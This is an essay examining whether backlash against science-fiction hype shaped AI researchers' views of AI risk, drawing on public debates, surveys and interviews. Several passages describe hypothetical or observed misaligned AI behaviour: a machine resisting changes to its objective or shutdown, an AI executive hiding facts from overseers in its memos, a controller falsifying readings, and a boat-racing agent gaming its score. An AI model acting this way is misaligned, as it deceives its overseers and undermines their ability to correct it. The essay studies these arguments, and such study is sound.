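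LeCun and Russell disagreed most sharply about whether people would be able to correct a bad objective in time. LeCun said Facebook had stopped maximising clicks several years earlier and had since stopped using time spent in the app as a criterion. Russell took this as proof of his point. He argued that Facebook's platform was not very intelligent but was extremely powerful because it reached billions of people, "and yet they put the wrong objective function into it". LeCun saw it as an unremarkable case in which a company had responded to side effects after they emerged.

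The example supports LeCun's view that people can fix a bad objective and Russell's view that skilled engineers will choose one. It is weaker evidence about superintelligence, because the platform's software could neither foresee that engineers would change its objective nor try to stop them. Russell did argue that nobody could switch the software off, but he blamed this on the profit-seeking company that ran it.

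LeCun and Russell also drew opposite lessons from companies. LeCun had told Axios that laws keep companies in check, and in the thread he wrote that societies had been designing objectives for "super-human entities" such as companies and governments for millennia. He expected machines to be easier to control, because engineers can change a machine's objective directly, whereas laws can only reward or punish people. He believed existential threats "have to be explicitly designed as such". Russell cited climate change in reply. Nobody created fossil-fuel companies to endanger humanity, but they pursued profit, foresaw global warming decades ago and, in his account, outwitted everyone else.

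LeCun's point about direct control holds as long as the machine doesn't stop engineers from changing it. In his closing list, he described the remaining disagreement as the risk of accidentally producing powerful systems with objectives that were badly designed "and (somehow) un-modifiable". Instrumental subgoals are meant to explain that "somehow", because a machine that expects to score less under a new objective has a reason to prevent the change. LeCun answered that instrumental subgoals are much weaker drives than built-in objectives, and again gave the example of orangutans, which don't try to dominate others. But orangutans do try to stay alive, and in Russell's example the strength of the subgoal depends only on how much reward the robot would otherwise lose.

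Bengio, who had been summarising the argument for both sides, thought it depended on whether people could handle misaligned values. He suggested that LeCun and Zador might be satisfied with a 99.9% probability of success, while Russell would not accept the remaining risk. With about 7.7 billion people alive in 2019, a 0.1% chance of killing everyone meant an expected loss of 7.7 million lives. People who agree on the 0.1% can still disagree about how much effort it warrants.

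Bengio's view was between the two. He worried that mistakes would do more harm as AI systems and companies became more powerful, leaving little time to react, and that someone might release dangerous AI out of greed or stupidity. He also told LeCun that they were both trying to say that all this was "quite different from the terminator scenarios" in the media. This is some of the best evidence in the thread that opposing hype shaped researchers' views, because it suggests that both men were still thinking about the press while arguing with Russell.

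LeCun also thought it was too early to settle the matter. He said the AI systems of the time were trained in advance and then carried out a task without regard to the objective, so they could not depart from what they had learned. He wrote that until somebody had at least the beginning of a design for an autonomous machine, they were "arguing about the sex of angels". Russell answered that people could see that a wrong objective would be a problem without knowing how a future machine would achieve it. Bengio thought it was not too early to start thinking about the matter.

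LeCun's comments in the thread make it hard to attribute his scepticism to confusion. He could restate the alignment argument, and he denied particular premises. He might have dismissed it first and found his reasons later, but those reasons had been fairly stable. In 2016 he was already writing that a takeover would require many stupid engineering mistakes. People who read only the article would have missed this debate, because the article discussed Skynet and orangutans, and the coffee robot came up only in the Facebook comments.

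### Russell's catalogue of poor arguments

Russell had a lower opinion of his opponents' reasoning. In the October 2019 issue of the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum, he went through arguments he had read or heard at conferences, some of which he thought hardly deserved an answer. One was that calculators are superhuman at arithmetic and haven't taken over the world. Another was that machines have never killed millions of people, so they never will. A third was that nothing in the universe, including intelligence, can be infinite, so we needn't worry about superintelligence.

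He said the most common response among AI researchers was that "we can always just switch it off". He replied that a superintelligent machine would have thought of this too, and that relying on the switch was like expecting to beat AlphaGo, DeepMind's champion Go program, just by putting stones on the right squares. His reply applies to a machine already far more capable than people. Someone who expects gradual progress could answer that people will have switched off many weaker machines first and learned from them.

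The writer Kevin Kelly had argued that "smarter than humans" means nothing because intelligence has many dimensions. Russell answered that chimpanzees probably have better short-term memory than people, yet people still decide whether chimpanzees survive. Steven Pinker trusted the safety culture of advanced societies, and Russell replied that such a culture consists of people pointing out how things might fail. Etzioni and Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had treated warnings about AI as denials of its benefits. Russell thought this was also odd, since nuclear safety engineers are not against electricity.

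Russell also discussed an argument by Rodney Brooks that went further than Brooks's essay on malevolent AI. Brooks thought that any program smart enough to subvert human society in pursuit of its goals would have to understand that it was causing problems for people. Russell agreed that the machine might understand this, but argued that it would have no reason to avoid the harm if its goal didn't include the things it was damaging. For example, a power-plant controller could predict every case of asthma its smoke would cause and still set the fuel rate to 100.

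Only one of the roughly dozen arguments in Russell's catalogue depends on the film scenario. It is the claim, which he attributed to Pinker and LeCun, that machines won't have destructive emotions unless people build them in. Most of the others, if they fail, fail for different reasons. So even Russell, the critics' most forceful opponent, choosing the arguments he found weakest, didn't present the critics mainly as people who had confused his concern with *The Terminator*.

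One case does closely fit the claim that opposing science fiction hype shaped researchers' views of AI risk. In 2016 AI100, a long-term study of AI based at Stanford, published a report stating that, "unlike in the movies", superhuman robots were not on the horizon and were probably not even possible. Correcting the movies had led the researchers to make a much stronger claim than the correction required. Russell knew of no earlier case in which serious AI researchers had publicly called such AI impossible. He complained that they gave no evidence, and the report made him suspect tribalism.

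### Debates before an audience

On 30 June 2015 the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, held one of the first public debates on AI risk after the warnings of 2014. Its announcement, *Are Super Intelligent Computers Really A Threat to Humanity?* (2015), mentioned that year's "parade of digital supervillains" in films such as *Avengers: Age of Ultron* and *Terminator: Genisys*. Krakovna's *ITIF panel on superintelligence with Russell and Soares* (2015) lists the panellists as Russell; Nate Soares, the director of MIRI; the AI researchers Manuela Veloso and Ronald Arkin; and ITIF's president, Robert Atkinson.

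Reporters covered the alignment argument and understood it despite the films. CIO's *The Terminator question* quoted Russell as saying there is a problem if a system looks further ahead than you and doesn't have exactly the same goals, and explained that such a system could avoid a shutdown. According to InsideSources, Soares complained that he could hardly appear in a news article "without two pictures of the Terminator".

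Atkinson objected most strongly to the warnings, and he was the only panellist who didn't work on AI. FedScoop's *Is artificial intelligence a threat?* reported that he accused some of the others of Luddism and rebuked them for suggesting to policymakers and the media "that we could all die". He feared that talk of doomsday would dry up research funds, but he also supported funding safety work, so he objected to how people talked about the danger. Veloso was doubtful for a technical reason, because she didn't think anyone would soon combine abilities such as language and planning in one system, though she too wanted more research on protections. Arkin thought society should not leave the matter to AI researchers, whom he called "an arrogant crew".

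According to ITIF's *Will Super Intelligent Computers Become an Existential Threat to Humanity?* (2015), the panellists' estimates of how long superhuman AI might take to arrive ranged from 5 to 150 years. They generally agreed that researchers should try to make machines perform as designed, without unintended consequences, and ITIF's summary added that Sarah Connor, the heroine of the *Terminator* films, would probably agree.

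#### Asilomar and Palm Springs

The Future of Life Institute held a larger, private conference at Asilomar in January 2017. One panel was titled "Superintelligence: Science or fiction?", but nobody on it argued for "fiction". The nine speakers included Russell, Bostrom, Musk, Kurzweil and Bart Selman, who had co-chaired the earlier Asilomar panel. *Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and the Feud Over Killer Robots* (Metz, 2018) reports that the moderator asked each of them whether superintelligence was possible. Everyone said yes until Musk, who was last, said "No" and the audience laughed, knowing he was joking.

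The writer and podcaster Sam Harris used the panel to attack the argument from timing. Big Think quotes him as saying that people who find 50 or 100 years consoling are assuming that this is enough time to learn how to build such a system safely. Etzioni's argument had depended on that assumption, but neither he nor LeCun was on the panel to answer. Both had spoken that morning on a panel about how to create human-level AI, according to the programme in *Beneficial AI 2017* (Conn, 2017).

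The sceptics who attended at least heard respected colleagues make the case for alignment research. In Slate Star Codex's *Notes From The Asilomar Conference On Beneficial AI* (2017), Scott Alexander called the conference a "coming-out party" for the subject and reported that a talk on breaking the taboo around it was among the best received. He thought the conference had convinced everyone there that the others valued alignment research, whether or not they did.

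Etzioni was not persuaded. In March 2018, at a private conference in Palm Springs, Harris warned that a race to build AI might leave too little time to make superintelligence safe. Brooks told him, "This is something you have made up," and implied that nobody could prove the claim right or wrong. Etzioni then spoke against Harris on stage for three minutes. According to Metz, Etzioni said that current systems were too limited to justify so much worry, and that among AI scientists, worrying now was "very much a fringe argument". He attributed the worry to philosophers, social scientists and writers, although Russell had answered him in print 16 months earlier.

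Brooks's complaint about evidence was partly fair, because nobody in 2018 could test how a superintelligent machine would react to correction. But researchers could already observe machines pursuing badly specified goals. Metz describes how OpenAI, which Musk had helped found, trained a program to win points in a boat-racing game. The program scored by spinning in circles, hitting walls and ramming other boats.

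#### New York, 2018

Fiction was more prominent at events for the general public. At the American Museum of Natural History's *2018 Isaac Asimov Memorial Debate*, the host, Neil deGrasse Tyson, asked Helen Greiner, a co-founder of the company that makes the Roomba, to recite Asimov's laws of robotics. He also jokingly asked whether a Roomba had ever killed anyone. Greiner said no, and added that the worst accident her company had imagined was a Roomba pulling embers out of a fireplace and burning the house down. In that scenario, the robot would cause harm without malice, in the course of cleaning.

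On 1 June LeCun and Max Tegmark took part in the World Science Festival's *Teach Your Robots Well* (2018), subtitled "Will Self-taught Robots be the End of Us?" The evening began with film clips and with warnings from Hawking, Musk and Bill Gates. The moderator, Tim Urban, then told the audience they were "properly creeped out".

LeCun brought up the *Terminator* himself, as an example of wrongly expecting intelligent machines to have human characteristics. AiPT!'s *[WSF18] ‘Teach Your Robots Well’* reports that he also called *Ex Machina* preposterous, partly because a single inventor builds the conscious machine, whereas real progress would take thousands of people. Tegmark agreed that the *Terminator* story was silly, but worried more that intelligence gives power to whoever controls it and that capable machines might design still more capable ones.

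Urban then brought up consciousness, which he called the elephant in the room, and the panel spent much of the discussion on it. Tegmark considered it morally important but "a total red herring" as a reason to fear machines, since someone chased by a heat-seeking missile doesn't care how the missile feels.

Later in the World Science Festival transcript, LeCun raised the alignment problem unprompted. He said that an autonomous machine would need built-in drives, and that "the big question" was how to align those drives with human values. He said engineers could write a few simple rules by hand, such as not waving a knife around near people, but there were probably thousands of such rules. People would, he said, have to train machines to tell good from evil.

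LeCun expected researchers to have time to learn how to make machines behave. He said the first autonomous machine would be about as intelligent as a rat or a cat and wouldn't take over the world, so researchers could learn by working with it. He gave this answer to the alignment argument more than a year before "Don't Fear the Terminator", in which he and Zador left out both the problem and the answer.

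## What researchers said in surveys and private interviews

Very few AI researchers wrote op-eds about killer robots or argued with Russell on Facebook. Learning what the rest thought required asking them individually, preferably in confidence. If opposing science fiction hype did shape researchers' views of AI risk, many of them should take the alignment argument seriously when they hear it without references to science fiction.

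### The 2016 survey

AI Impacts came closest to testing this prediction, two months after Etzioni asked AAAI fellows when superintelligence would arrive. For *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), Grace, Salvatier and colleagues contacted 1,634 researchers who published at NIPS and ICML in 2015, two of the main machine learning conferences, and 352 (21%) replied in May and June 2016. The invitation offered a financial reward but didn't mention the subject, so people who thought AI risk was silly had no special reason to delete it.

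Each respondent received a random selection of questions. Some read Russell's argument from the Edge exchange, including his remark that the concern was not "spooky emergent consciousness", and then answered three questions about the argument.

| Does the argument point at an important problem? | How valuable is work on it today, compared with other AI problems? | How hard is it, compared with other AI problems? |
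|---|---|---|
| Not a real problem: 11% | Much less valuable: 22% | Much easier: 7% |
| Not an important problem: 19% | Less valuable: 41% | Easier: 19% |
| Moderately important: 31% | As valuable: 28% | As hard: 42% |
| Very important: 34% | More valuable: 7% | Harder: 23% |
| Among the most important in the field: 5% | Much more valuable: 1.4% | Much harder: 10% |

Seventy percent of respondents thought Russell had identified a problem of at least moderate importance, and only 11% denied that it was real. But 63% thought it less valuable to work on than other problems in AI.

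If the same respondents answered the first two questions, at least 33% must have called the problem at least moderately important (as 70% did) and also called work on it less valuable (as 63% did). These researchers accepted that the problem mattered but preferred to leave it for later, much as Ng did when he compared it to overpopulation on Mars. A belief that dangerous AI was far off explains that combination, while confusion with *The Terminator* does not.

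The respondents also distinguished between arguments. When Grace and colleagues described the argument for an intelligence explosion, half the respondents gave it a 40% chance or less of being broadly correct, and only 29% thought it likely. Most didn't reject Russell's argument, though a researcher who rejected anything that sounded like science fiction probably would have.

Asked about the long-run effect of machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people, the median respondent also gave a 5% chance to an "extremely bad" outcome, such as human extinction. The median for an extremely good outcome was 20%. Forty-eight percent wanted society to give AI safety research a higher priority, and 12% wanted a lower one. But the questionnaire's definition of safety research included making algorithms easier to interpret, which many researchers would support without worrying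 about extinction.

### Did removing the film change anyone's mind?

The 70% does not establish the causal claim, even though it came from stating the argument without consciousness or evil robots. The claim requires that reading Russell's version made researchers more sympathetic, and nobody measured their views beforehand. Perhaps most of them had never confused his argument with the evil-robot story. A better experiment would have given half the respondents Russell's argument and the other half a newspaper story about Hawking's warning, then asked both groups about misspecified goals.

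The answer options may also have made agreement look stronger. Three of the five began with "yes", and a polite or uncertain person could choose "moderately important" without much thought. Only 39% chose one of the two stronger answers. The question was also about the importance of a problem rather than the chance of a catastrophe. A researcher who had watched a program win a game by exploiting its scoring rule could call misspecified goals very important without considering extinction.

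The 70% and the dismissive op-eds came mostly from different people, so the gap between them doesn't show that researchers were more worried in private than in public. The survey's respondents had a median career of six years, whereas newspapers quoted well-known figures like Brooks and LeCun. The gap could reflect age or fame as easily as a norm against speaking up.

Michael Littman's public and private views can be roughly compared, because he spoke about AI risk both to the press and in a 2017 conversation with jefftk, a blogger who was assessing the risk from superintelligence. He told jefftk that machines would probably become as smart as people eventually, but he didn't consider work on long-term AI risk valuable. He sounded no more worried in private than in public.

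### What researchers thought other people had misunderstood

In the 2016 questionnaire, researchers were also asked to rate how far people's concerns about future AI were due to misunderstandings of AI research, and to describe the most important misunderstandings. According to AI Impacts, 118 people answered the first question and 74 of them answered the second. Most thought misunderstandings explained a good deal of the concern. One person sorted the written answers into categories and another checked them.

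| What worried people supposedly get wrong | Number of answers |
|---|---|
| They underestimate how far away general AI is at the current rate | 13 |
| They think AI will control people or be in conflict with them | 11 |
| They overestimate current AI in other ways | 10 |
| They underestimate the gap between current AI and open-ended tasks | 9 |
| They are overly influenced by fiction | 7 |
| They expect AI to make people obsolete | 7 |
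| They expect AI to be human-like or sentient | 6 |
| They are influenced by poor reporting | 5 |
| They think AI will go outside its programming | 5 |
| They expect sudden or surprising events | 5 |

Some answers fell into several categories, so adding up the categories can count the same person more than once. Fiction, sentience and poor reporting received 18 mentions in total, from between 7 and 18 people, or at most 24% of those who described a misunderstanding. The three categories about overestimating current AI, or how close it is to general AI, received 32 mentions, from between 13 and 32 people.

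How much the film scenario mattered depends on how one classifies the 11 answers about control and conflict. If these and the five answers about AI going outside its programming are complaints about Skynet, the film scenario has 34 mentions, slightly more than the complaint that AI is overrated. But the alignment argument also includes the possibility that an AI system could come into conflict with people. In *What do ML researchers think you are wrong about?* (2017), Grace suspected that some of these answers were aimed at people like her, who worry about AI risk for reasons other than the film scenario.

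Grace also admitted that the question was too broad. "People's concerns" could mean Russell's point about a system that optimises only some of the variables people care about, or reporters' worries about killer sex robots. The question normally came before Russell's argument in the questionnaire. A respondent who blamed the concern on films could have been accurately describing newspaper coverage, and could then have agreed with Russell a few pages later.

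Some researchers in the 2016 survey, unprompted, associated concern about AI with fiction and bad journalism, which fits the causal claim better than anything else in the survey. For most of those who answered, though, it wasn't the main complaint. Grace thought the three categories about overrated AI expressed one view. As she put it together from the answers, people see a few impressive demonstrations and don't realise that these are a large share of what AI can do. On this view, even a machine that could live successfully as a rat would be wildly ambitious, so human-level AI must be unimaginably far away.

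This view persuaded her that general AI was probably further off than she had thought. But she also suspected a misunderstanding unrelated to films. Researchers often assume that nobody should worry about something decades before it happens, so when they meet a worried person, they think that person expects dangerous AI soon, and they reply that it isn't coming soon. The worried person may have agreed all along. Etzioni's use of his poll looks like an example of this.

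### How firm was "far off"?

Many researchers said they weren't worried about AI risk because advanced AI was far off, so it matters how they estimated when it would arrive. Grace and colleagues worded questions about the same future in several ways and got very different answers.

Some respondents estimated when machines would have a 50% chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people. Their median answer was 40 years away. Others estimated the chance that this would happen within 40 years, and their median answer was 30%. If the two groups had held consistent views, the second median would have been about 50%.

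Asking about jobs made a larger difference. When respondents first considered particular occupations, such as surgeon and truck driver, and then the automation of all of them, the median date for an even chance was 90 years away instead of 40. Among respondents asked to give probabilities, the median chance that machines would be able to do all tasks within 20 years was 10%, while the median chance that they would be able to do all jobs was 0.01%. The chance for jobs should be at least as high as the chance for tasks, because machines that can do every task can do every job.

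A third of those asked said they had thought only "a little" or "very little" about when human-level AI would arrive, so a researcher who called it a century away may have been sincere without having a settled forecast. Some of the belief that dangerous AI was remote may have reflected a general attitude to grand predictions, which is close to the causal claim about hype. Researchers could also have inherited that attitude, since respondents had a median career of six years and few had worked through an AI winter themselves.

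The forecasts also varied by region. Researchers who had been undergraduates in Asia gave human-level AI an even chance of arriving within 30 years, while those who had been undergraduates in North America gave it an even chance within 74 years. Different experiences of hype might explain the gap, but so might many other things, and Grace and colleagues didn't ask about the cause.

### Who answered

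The survey's response rate was 21%, so answers from the researchers who didn't reply could have changed the results. Grace and colleagues looked up a random sample of 399 nonrespondents, who averaged 4,528 citations and 11.1 years in the field, compared with 2,741 citations and 8.6 years for respondents. They considered the differences small, and neither seniority nor citations predicted when a respondent expected human-level AI. Still, established researchers, the group reporters were most likely to call, were somewhat less likely to reply.

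If only 40% of the people who didn't reply would have called Russell's problem at least moderately important, the figure for everyone contacted would be about 46% (0.21 × 70% + 0.79 × 40%), a large minority instead of a majority. The survey results don't exclude this possibility, but there is no evidence that those who didn't reply were this much more sceptical, and the neutral invitation makes it less likely.

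The people who wrote the questions were not neutral either. One of them, Allan Dafoe, joined Russell in answering Etzioni that November, and the Future of Life Institute helped fund the work. They published the full wording, which shows that they chose a version of the argument written by Russell, its best-known defender. A critic might have asked about Russell's argument and LeCun's reply together.

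### Gates's interviews

Interviews can show why researchers agree with a statement, which multiple-choice surveys can't. In February and March 2022, before the release of ChatGPT, Vael Gates, then a postdoctoral researcher at Stanford, interviewed 97 AI researchers. According to Gates's *Interviews*, 92 of them were randomly selected from people who had submitted papers to the 2021 NeurIPS (formerly NIPS) or ICML conferences, and the other five were recommended. According to *Transcripts of interviews with AI researchers* (Gates, 2022), for the first 11 transcripts to be released, Gates emailed strangers, paid them to take part and spoke to each for 40 to 60 minutes on Zoom.

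Gates presented the alignment argument in two stages. In the first, somebody tells an AI acting as chief executive to maximise profits while trying not to exploit people or cause side effects. Because nobody knows how to express these goals mathematically, the system may do what it was told rather than what was intended. In the second, people must approve the system's plans from a one-page memo. The system notices that certain facts would lead them to shut it down, so it leaves those facts out, just as the power-plant controller falsifies its readings. Gates pointed out that the system does this even though nobody gave it an instinct for self-preservation.

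After each stage, Gates asked whether the argument was right and whether the result would be dangerous. Of the 95 people who answered about the first stage, 55 called the argument valid at some point in the conversation, as did 55 of the 91 who answered about the second. These counts are generous because they include people who agreed once and objected later. Even so, they suggest a field split roughly in half over the idea rather than united in ridiculing it.

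#### The objections

Those who rejected the first stage often said that researchers would solve the problem in the normal course of AI development, or that testing would catch the faults before people used the systems. Some said designers wouldn't choose such a harmful objective. Others said perfect alignment wasn't necessary, or that people have alignment problems too. The most common objections to the second stage were that nobody would design the system's objective this way and that people or other AI systems would supervise the system.

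LeCun had made nearly all of these points to Russell in 2019. A mostly random sample of researchers raised the same objections, which suggests that he wasn't improvising to win an argument. These were ordinary beliefs among people who build AI systems. Each contradicts a premise of the alignment argument, and none relies on machines lacking consciousness.

About three quarters of the interviewees expected advanced AI eventually. Of these, only 32% gave a date within 50 years, while 40% gave one between 50 and 200 years away, and some gave more than one answer. Those who thought it would never happen usually said they couldn't see a route to it from current methods. People who expected advanced AI at some point were also more likely to accept the two arguments. The arguments may seem pointless to those who think the machine can never exist, or some people may be more open to speculation about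 AI.

#### How often fiction came up

Science fiction rarely came up in the interviews, as far as the coding shows. Of the 97 interviewees, five were tagged for intuitions that came from the media, and six mentioned the paperclip thought experiment. The tagging was patchy, so the true numbers may be higher. Searching the transcripts for "science fiction" would overcount, because Gates's script invited people to put on a "science fiction forecasting hat" before describing the world in 50 years.

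Interviewees who brought up fiction weren't necessarily dismissing the danger, and a science-fiction story helped one of them understand the argument. In *Interview with cvgig*, an anonymous computational neuroscientist told Gates on 24 March 2022 that Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics illustrate the alignment problem, and that very simple objectives have pathological consequences in large, complex systems. The neuroscientist compared this with image-recognition programs, which can give absurd answers after tiny changes to a picture.

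The neuroscientist had never heard of AI alignment and "completely" agreed with the first stage of the argument. The neuroscientist gave a more qualified reply to the second stage, saying that it depended on the objective and that it seemed "pretty ridiculous" to build a chief executive that maximised profit instead of people's happiness. But the neuroscientist expected that better objectives would also have unintended effects, and thought these would be much worse in a general AI than in an image classifier.

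None of this made the neuroscientist want to work on the problem. The scientist thought that general AI was more than 50 years away, that their own research wasn't contributing to the danger, and that climate change, pandemics and nuclear war were more likely to cause collapse. Preventing long-term risks from AI was "something to get to eventually". Like the large middle group in the 2016 survey, the neuroscientist accepted most of the argument but gave other things priority.

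David Duvenaud, a machine-learning researcher at Toronto, was one of two early interviewees who let Gates publish their names. He was already worried, and estimated that he had spent 400 or 500 hours on AI safety research. In Gates's *Interview with David Duvenaud*, he complained that as the subject became better known, people were deliberately conflating it with making "a robot nanny that won't hurt your kid" or a factory robot that doesn't injure workers. Unlike confusion with stories about hostile machines, this makes the alignment argument sound like routine product safety. He feared that money meant for strange, neglected questions would go to self-driving cars.

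Interviewees used the word "hype" more often than they mentioned films, but they were usually referring to colleagues. Gates asked some interviewees which of their colleagues' beliefs about AI they would change. Of the 41 who answered, 13 said AI was overhyped, and 18 wished colleagues cared more about ethics or safety, though this included everyday concerns such as fairness.

#### What an hour of conversation changed

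Gates contacted most of the interviewees again five or six months later, and 82 replied. Of these, 42 (51%) said the interview had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 12 (15%) said it led them to do something new in their work. If a taboo had been strong enough to keep researchers from thinking about the subject, an hour-long interview should have had less effect.

There are reasons to discount these figures. Interviewees may have wanted to please a friendly interviewer who had paid them, and Gates thought that the relationship between interviewer and interviewee affects how open someone is, whatever the quality of the arguments. Gates also tended to skip questions about working on alignment when an interviewee seemed frustrated or had rejected the arguments.

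Agreement seldom led to action either. Of the 55 people who discussed whether they would work on alignment, 13 were potentially interested. Almost all of the 13 said they would first need more knowledge, a specific research question or some incentive. Others had different skills or priorities, or wanted to see the problem in existing systems first. Eleven of the 13 answered the later email, and none reported doing anything new at work. Fear of ridicule might explain a little of this, but the reasons the researchers gave are the same ones that keep most people from changing fields.

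About three quarters of the interviewees had heard of AI safety in some form, but only 41% had heard of AI alignment. Thirty people who hadn't heard of alignment accepted the first argument when Gates explained it, so their earlier unfamiliarity with it can't be counted as dismissal. Opposing science fiction hype could still have affected their views indirectly, if public rebuttals about robots and consciousness were part of the reason the argument had never reached them.

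### Researchers' mistakes about one another

A norm can survive even if most people don't believe in it, as long as each person thinks that the others do. In May and June 2022, Julian Michael and colleagues tested beliefs of this kind among researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with human language. Respondents to their NLP Community Metasurvey gave their own opinions on disputed questions and predicted how their colleagues would answer.

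Respondents most misjudged their colleagues' views on scaling, the practice of improving AI by using more data and computing power. They guessed that 47% would agree that scaling up existing methods could solve practically any important problem in their field. Only 17% agreed, and the rest disagreed or were undecided.

The metasurvey's result about scaling bears on the second step of the causal claim, in which researchers set out to correct hype. A researcher who believes that half the field has fallen for exaggerated promises has good reason to speak up against them, and may distrust any argument that starts by assuming very capable AI. That distrust would rest partly on misjudging colleagues, much as earlier complaints about the press rested partly on misjudging the average article. But the result doesn't show that researchers underestimated each other's worry about catastrophe, which would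 have to be true if mutual misunderstanding kept them silent.

In the same survey, however, 36% of the NLP researchers agreed that decisions made by AI systems could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. The word "plausibly" made the statement easier to agree with, but some people who feared smaller disasters will have disagreed because of the comparison with nuclear war. The statement also left open how the catastrophe would happen, so a military system that launched missiles by mistake would count.

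### Surveys since ChatGPT

AI Impacts repeated its survey on a much larger scale in the autumn of 2023, with 2,778 respondents who had published at leading AI venues. About 15% of those contacted replied. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reported that 54% now considered the alignment problem very important or among the most important problems in the field, compared with 39% for Russell's argument in 2016. As before, most did not think it more valuable to work on today than other problems. The different mix of conferences may explain some of the rise, but the rise is hard to reconcile with a strengthening norm of dismissal in the field.

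In the same survey, the wording of the question affected the answers. Some respondents estimated the chance that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, and their median answer was 5%. Others estimated the chance that people's inability to control advanced AI would cause the same outcomes, and their median was 10%. The second estimate should be no higher than the first, because losing control of AI is only one of the ways AI advances could cause those outcomes. Mentioning loss of control probably brought a specific story to mind, and specific stories tend to feel more likely than general possibilities. Depending on the question, between 38% and 51% of respondents put the chance at 10% or more.

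A University College London survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers seems to contradict these findings. Only about 3% were most worried about long-term existential risk. Newspaper readers who saw that figure beside AI Impacts' could reasonably have doubted that both surveys covered the same profession.

Researchers who are most worried about another harm may well still see a real chance that AI will cause human extinction. If 100 researchers each saw a 5% chance of extinction and a 90% chance that AI would flood the internet with false information, they might all be most worried about false information. The share most worried about existential risk would then be zero, while AI Impacts would report a median 5% chance of extinction for the same group. The UCL figure is good evidence that most researchers put other harms first, but it doesn't show that 97% consider existential risk negligible,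 let alone that they dismiss it as science fiction.

In a 2025 survey of 111 AI experts, Severin Field examined whether differences in knowledge explained the disagreement. While 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", the usual name for the argument about instrumental subgoals. The least worried experts tended to be the least familiar with such concepts. Field therefore thought clearer explanations of the basic ideas might help.

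The percentages are rough because only 111 people responded, and experts interested in AI safety may have been more willing to answer a questionnaire about it. The causation between worry and knowledge could also go in either direction, since people who find an argument unconvincing have little reason to learn its vocabulary. And people can understand the idea without knowing the vocabulary. Gates's neuroscientist, for example, had never heard "alignment" used in this sense but explained the problem quite well by referring to Asimov.

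## What it cost to raise the subject, and how worried researchers changed their language

The fourth step of the causal claim, that dismissal became a norm in the field, depends on what happened to researchers who brought up human extinction in front of their colleagues, because a norm exists only if people expect to be penalized for breaking it. Anonymous surveys can't show this. Most of the evidence comes from researchers who raised the subject anyway, and from how carefully others chose their words.

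### How a public boundary becomes a norm

Scientists often point publicly to certain characteristics of science to set it apart from an activity they consider unscientific. The sociologist Thomas Gieryn named this "boundary-work" in *Boundary-Work and the Demarcation of Science from Non-Science* (1983). He thought it helped scientists win authority and career opportunities, deny both to people they regarded as pseudoscientists, and keep politicians from interfering in research.

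The characteristics scientists attribute to science depend on the rival they are arguing against. The Victorian physicist John Tyndall, who wanted more public support for science, described it as empirical and useful when he was arguing against the Church. When he was arguing against engineers, who many people thought had built steam engines and telegraphs without help from science, he described it as theoretical and valuable for its own sake. Gieryn didn't think Tyndall was dishonest, since science has both sides. Brooks was doing the same kind of boundary work when he told the public that AI was a tool and traced the fear of it to the movies. He needn't have been cynical either, since AI was a tool in 2014.

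Gieryn's account of phrenology shows how a public boundary around science can start to affect careers. In early nineteenth-century Edinburgh, George Combe taught that the bumps on a person's skull revealed their character. The city's anatomists objected that he had religious ambitions, that his theory was too vague to test, and that he appealed to popular opinion instead of experts. Critics of AI risk have made similar complaints. Lanier called the fear of a takeover a religious story, Brooks implied that nobody could prove Sam Harris right or wrong, and Etzioni attributed the worry to philosophers and writers.

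Besides losing the argument, Combe failed to get the chair of logic at Edinburgh University. Phrenologists could not use the lecture halls of the Edinburgh School of Arts, and the Royal Society of Edinburgh rarely discussed their claims. Meanwhile, physiologists adopted a few phrenological ideas but did not accept Combe as one of them.

Combe's claims about skulls were wrong, so boundary work can keep out bad ideas as well as good ones. The concept suggests how the third step of the causal claim could lead to the fourth. If a famous researcher tells a reporter that the worry comes from films, a student who shares the worry, and who may need a reference from that researcher, has to consider whether admitting it will make him look unable to tell research from fiction.

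### Krueger in Montreal

David Krueger was such a student. In late 2012 he watched an online course on neural networks by Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of deep learning. He had thought human-level AI was probably at least a century away, but now a couple of decades seemed more likely. This alarmed him, and in 2013 he began a master's degree at the University of Montreal, where Bengio was one of his supervisors. He expected to find that the experts either had good reasons not to worry, were looking forward to AI replacing humanity, or hadn't really thought about it. A few did welcome the prospect, but the rest hadn't really thought about it.

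Krueger kept quiet at first. In the earliest conversation he remembers, a labmate asked over drinks what would happen once AI became superhuman. Krueger said it would probably "eat the earth", and everyone looked at him as if he were crazy. He tried to explain that the AI would want to colonise the universe and would have better uses for the matter people are made of.

By Krueger's account, this happened before Bostrom's book came out, so the headlines that followed it can't have caused the reaction. People who had never seen *The Terminator* might have stared at him too, because he started with the alignment argument's most startling conclusion and, as he tells it, said nothing about a badly specified goal. That also makes the reaction a poor test of how researchers responded to the argument.

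After the book appeared, Krueger recalls, virtually all AI researchers were annoyed by what they saw as ignorant speculation in the media. Bengio said people were worried because they "read too much science fiction". He went on Radio-Canada to play down the danger, then sent the interview to his research group's mailing list along with an article criticising the January 2015 open letter. If Krueger remembers this correctly, it is the clearest case of a researcher sharing a rebuttal meant for the public with his own lab.

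Krueger replied to the whole list that he agreed more with the "alarmists". He thought public awareness was worth some distortion in the press, and he recommended Kruel's interviews to anyone who wanted more researchers' opinions. The discussion ran to 66 replies, of which Krueger wrote 21 and Bengio 11. Despite what he had said about science fiction, Bengio was willing to argue at length with a master's student. Krueger was unimpressed by the arguments. The one he remembers best, from a conversation around that time, is that whales have bigger brains than humans but aren't superintelligent. That argument may be weak, but it is about intelligence, not films.

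Krueger also believes that researchers had been happy to ignore the subject and discussed it only because the publicity made them feel they had to defend themselves. If he is right, the press coverage led to both the remark about science fiction and his first long discussion of AI risk with his colleagues.

#### From mockery to politeness

Krueger writes that in the early years, virtually everyone he spoke to about the danger mocked him or called him crazy or a fear-monger. Around 2016, people became polite. He would tell a stranger at a conference that he was trying to stop AI from taking over the world and killing everyone, and the stranger would say that was cool and describe their own work on computer vision. He felt they were treating him like a cult member, changing the subject to avoid hearing about his beliefs.

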